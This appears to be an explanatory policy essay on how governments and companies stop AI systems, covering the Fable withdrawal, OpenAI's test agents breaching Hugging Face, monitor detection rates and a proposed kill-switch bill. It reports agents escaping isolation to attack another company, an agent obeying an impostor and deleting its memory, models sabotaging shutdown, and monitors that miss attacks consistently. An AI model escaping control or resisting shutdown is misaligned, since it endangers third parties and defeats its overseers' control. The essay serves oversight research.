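Officials decided to act, so this was not an automatic trigger. But one disputed finding led to an all-or-nothing action against a product that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people.

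*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government, in a brief public explanation, said it feared hostile actors could get past the models' safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so officials may have tried persuasion before issuing the order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law allocates the power to stop dangerous systems, reports that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis.

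Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In later tests, every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company also argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no company could release a new one, because every safeguard in use has some weakness.

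Comparing Fable with other models was the right test, because withdrawing Fable prevents almost nothing if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal to lose. The government could also argue that someone who has got past a safeguard once may get further. Anthropic expects somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. On the evening of 12 June, officials may not have known how much Amazon's method could unlock, which could justify a short pause.

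Basing the pause on nationality is harder to justify, because even a perfect nationality check would not have identified the people who intended to misuse the model. Most foreign users are harmless, and an American who wanted to misuse the model would have kept access.

The shutdown also affected companies whose products relied on Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warned that a company could lose service even if all its staff were American. Switching to another model might help, but the company would first have to check that the replacement complied with its contracts and industry rules.

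### Bringing the models back in stages

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

Mythos came back first, although it was the more dangerous version. This was reasonable because Anthropic and the government knew who its users were. Anyone could use Fable, so preventing misuse depended more on its safeguards.

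Anthropic therefore trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier flags a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests than before. Because misuse is rare, most flagged requests are probably harmless. But the users who make them still get an answer, though a weaker one, which is a much smaller burden than losing the model.

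A narrower order in June could have restricted some of Fable's programming work until the classifier was ready. That would still have been disruptive, because the bypass was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which programmers make all the time. But students, translators and others who weren't programming could have kept using Fable.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score four things:

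- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion. A common score would make it easier to match the response to the danger. But if the score compares a bypass with existing tools, and every company's models improve at hacking at the same time, a bypass that would have been alarming a year earlier could score low because five other models offer the same help. An absolute limit on the harm a model can help cause would reduce that risk.

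### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI made the opposite mistake. In July, about 1,200 of its agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they set up a message board and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

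One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

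OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

Suppose the monitor raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are real. In half an hour, staff correctly settle 60% of each kind and remain unsure about the rest. The two possible defaults give these results:

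| Rule | Real dangers that continue | False alarms that cause a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless staff are sure the danger is real | 4 | 0 |
| Pause unless staff are sure the alarm is false | 0 | 36 |

Pausing by default prevents four missed triggers and causes 36 false ones, so it is worthwhile if letting a real danger continue does more than nine times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. An internal test easily meets that condition, since a pause wastes only some computing and staff time. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might not, because stopping could leave the records in disorder.

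The rule also changes the question that staff have to answer. On 27 June, they found the cause of the alert and judged that it was not serious enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, they should have to decide only whether the alarm is false, not how serious the activity is. The agents really were using a message board to move through the network, so under this rule staff should have had to pause the test. This protection depends on a strict reading of "false alarm". If staff start using it to mean "probably harmless", they can make the same mistake again, especially after a long night of false alerts.

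Accounts of the procedure differ on whether the work pauses automatically or someone has to pause it. According to CyberScoop, staff receive an alert within 30 minutes and unresolved problems automatically pause the work. If someone has to pause it, the work would continue when nobody answers the alert.

Half an hour is short compared with the warning of more than a day that OpenAI told Axios its current monitoring would have given its security team before the breach. But OpenAI built that monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, so this is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle a new kind of attack. Other attacks are also much faster; the thief who inflated the price of Tectonic's token needed only 20 minutes.

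OpenAI therefore aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would save the 30 minutes but remove the check on false alarms, so the monitor's errors would matter much more.

Those errors can be large, judging by figures from a similar system at Anthropic. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught half of the malicious behaviour in tests described in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. In ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, the monitor detected 8 of the attacks every time and never detected 20 of them. If these figures describe the same tests, half is the share of attacks the monitor caught at least once, and it caught between 23% and 47% in an average trial.

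The monitor missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials. If every attack had had an independent 23% chance of detection in each trial, only about 3 would have escaped all ten. The monitor evidently missed some attacks consistently rather than by chance. An automatic shutdown based on it would miss the same attacks however often it checked, so a second monitor would have to check something else, such as network traffic.

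### A stop command from the wrong person

An agent may also stop because it obeys someone who has no right to stop it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers try to break a group of AI agents for two weeks. The agents could send email, run commands on their own virtual machines and talk to people on Discord, a messaging service.

One researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused his requests. He then used the same display name to open a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted him as its owner.

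A stranger gained control of the agent by copying a name. On his instructions, the agent deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and gave him administrative access. According to the paper's summary, it also complied with an order to shut down, but a caption describes it only as beginning to prepare a shutdown.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in any channel. They note that this works only on services with such a number, and that requiring cryptographic proof of identity is safer. Requiring a signed command, like the signed licence for a chip, would have exposed the impostor immediately.

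Strict checks can also prevent a necessary stop. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button takes no permission or special knowledge. If it had required a password, even a rider who wanted to help could not have stopped the escalator.

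The right amount of checking therefore depends on what the command does. Many people could be allowed to pause an agent for a few minutes, because the owner can restart it. Deleting its memory or transferring control should require proof of identity. Someone could still keep pausing a rival's agent, so the owner needs a way to block people who misuse the pause command.

Other agents have resisted real stop commands. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. Those situations were artificial, and the comparable rate in a more realistic test was about 16%. But a stop that relies on the model's cooperation is still unreliable.

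Perez points out that a model can only produce output, which ordinary software has to carry out. An operator can therefore stop an agent by cancelling the passwords and digital keys that this software uses. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, works this way and can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. This method also helps with impostors, because the operator's system, rather than the agent, can check who gave the order. Cancelling keys works only if the agent has not obtained others or copied itself elsewhere.

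### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the American government a specific power to order such stops. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely.

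Before ordering an emergency stop, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that at least one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- the system hid an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
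- the system escaped control, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or pursuing a goal nobody had given it

The order would have to be proportionate. Under the bill, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. If Anthropic had prepared such measures before June, the government would have had alternatives to removing Fable altogether.

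A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force makes sense when a model is causing harm, because it could do much more damage during a week of appeals. Treating the government's silence as a refusal is harder to defend because, as in the British child benefit checks, the side that suffers from a mistake also suffers from a missing reply. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the system may return.

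Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model makes more than $20 million a day from it, so it might lose less by paying the penalty than by shutting the model down. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which is probably the stronger threat for the largest companies.

The bill does not fit either of the main events of 2026 very well. Tricking a model into describing software flaws is not one of the listed incidents, so the bill would probably not have authorised the order against Fable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly escaped control, but OpenAI could argue that they did so during structured testing. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers. Lieu's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the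 breach, so he may not have had such a case in mind.

The emergency power also applies only after an incident has occurred, even though the bill suggests graduated measures for a credible risk of one. Waiting for an incident reduces false triggers, but it means the power cannot be used to prevent the first deaths or the first escape.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Perez wrote in early October that Congress had still not enacted any federal power to stop AI systems.

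### How often nobody stops a harmful system

Perez argues that most harmful AI systems keep running. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Two language models from rival laboratories classified each case separately, using rules he fixed in advance, and he settled many of their disagreements. He left out 187 cases in which AI played only an incidental part.

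In 972 of the remaining 1,213 cases, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. The other 241 stopped as follows.

| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company or another private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A provider of hosting or similar services cut it off | 34 |
| A technical mechanism stopped it in real time | 32 |

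Built-in mechanisms, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the least common. Of the 972 cases without a stop, the clearest missed triggers were the 340 in which someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, no stop was available, but law or engineering could have provided one. Perez concluded that 506 of these lacked the legal authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

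This is a serious objection to worrying mainly about wrongful shutdowns. If harmful systems usually keep running, slower procedures and more signatures could make matters worse.

However, the 80% figure does not measure how often a stop would have helped. Perez does not count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, so the case of a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall counts as having had no stop, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. No official or committee could have acted in the second before the collision.

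The database is also a list of things that went wrong, so it may omit cases where an engineer quietly stopped a system before it hurt anyone. It leaves out most wrongful shutdowns too, because they harm people through the loss of the AI and not through what it did. The study therefore can't show whether failures to stop a harmful system are more common than wrongful shutdowns, let alone which do more harm.

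Some of the classifications are uncertain too. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five. He also classified deepfakes and similar fakes as cases where legal authority was missing, rather than technology, which raised the share of legal gaps. Someone who thinks platforms can't reliably detect such fakes would classify many of them as technical gaps. The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable, because it held when he used only cases on which the models agreed.

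Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven, of which only three apply to a system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar control, but gives no public authority the power to use it. A Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent danger to life. Vietnam lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

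This count understates what governments can do, because it leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. The US government stopped Fable with export controls, and agencies and courts ordered 99 of the stops in Perez's own data, many of them under ordinary law. Governments can act quickly under such laws, but the laws were designed for other purposes and may suit AI poorly, as the nationality rule did. None of the seven instruments fully sets out when a stopped system may resume. Anthropic and the government had to negotiate those terms in June while the models were offline.
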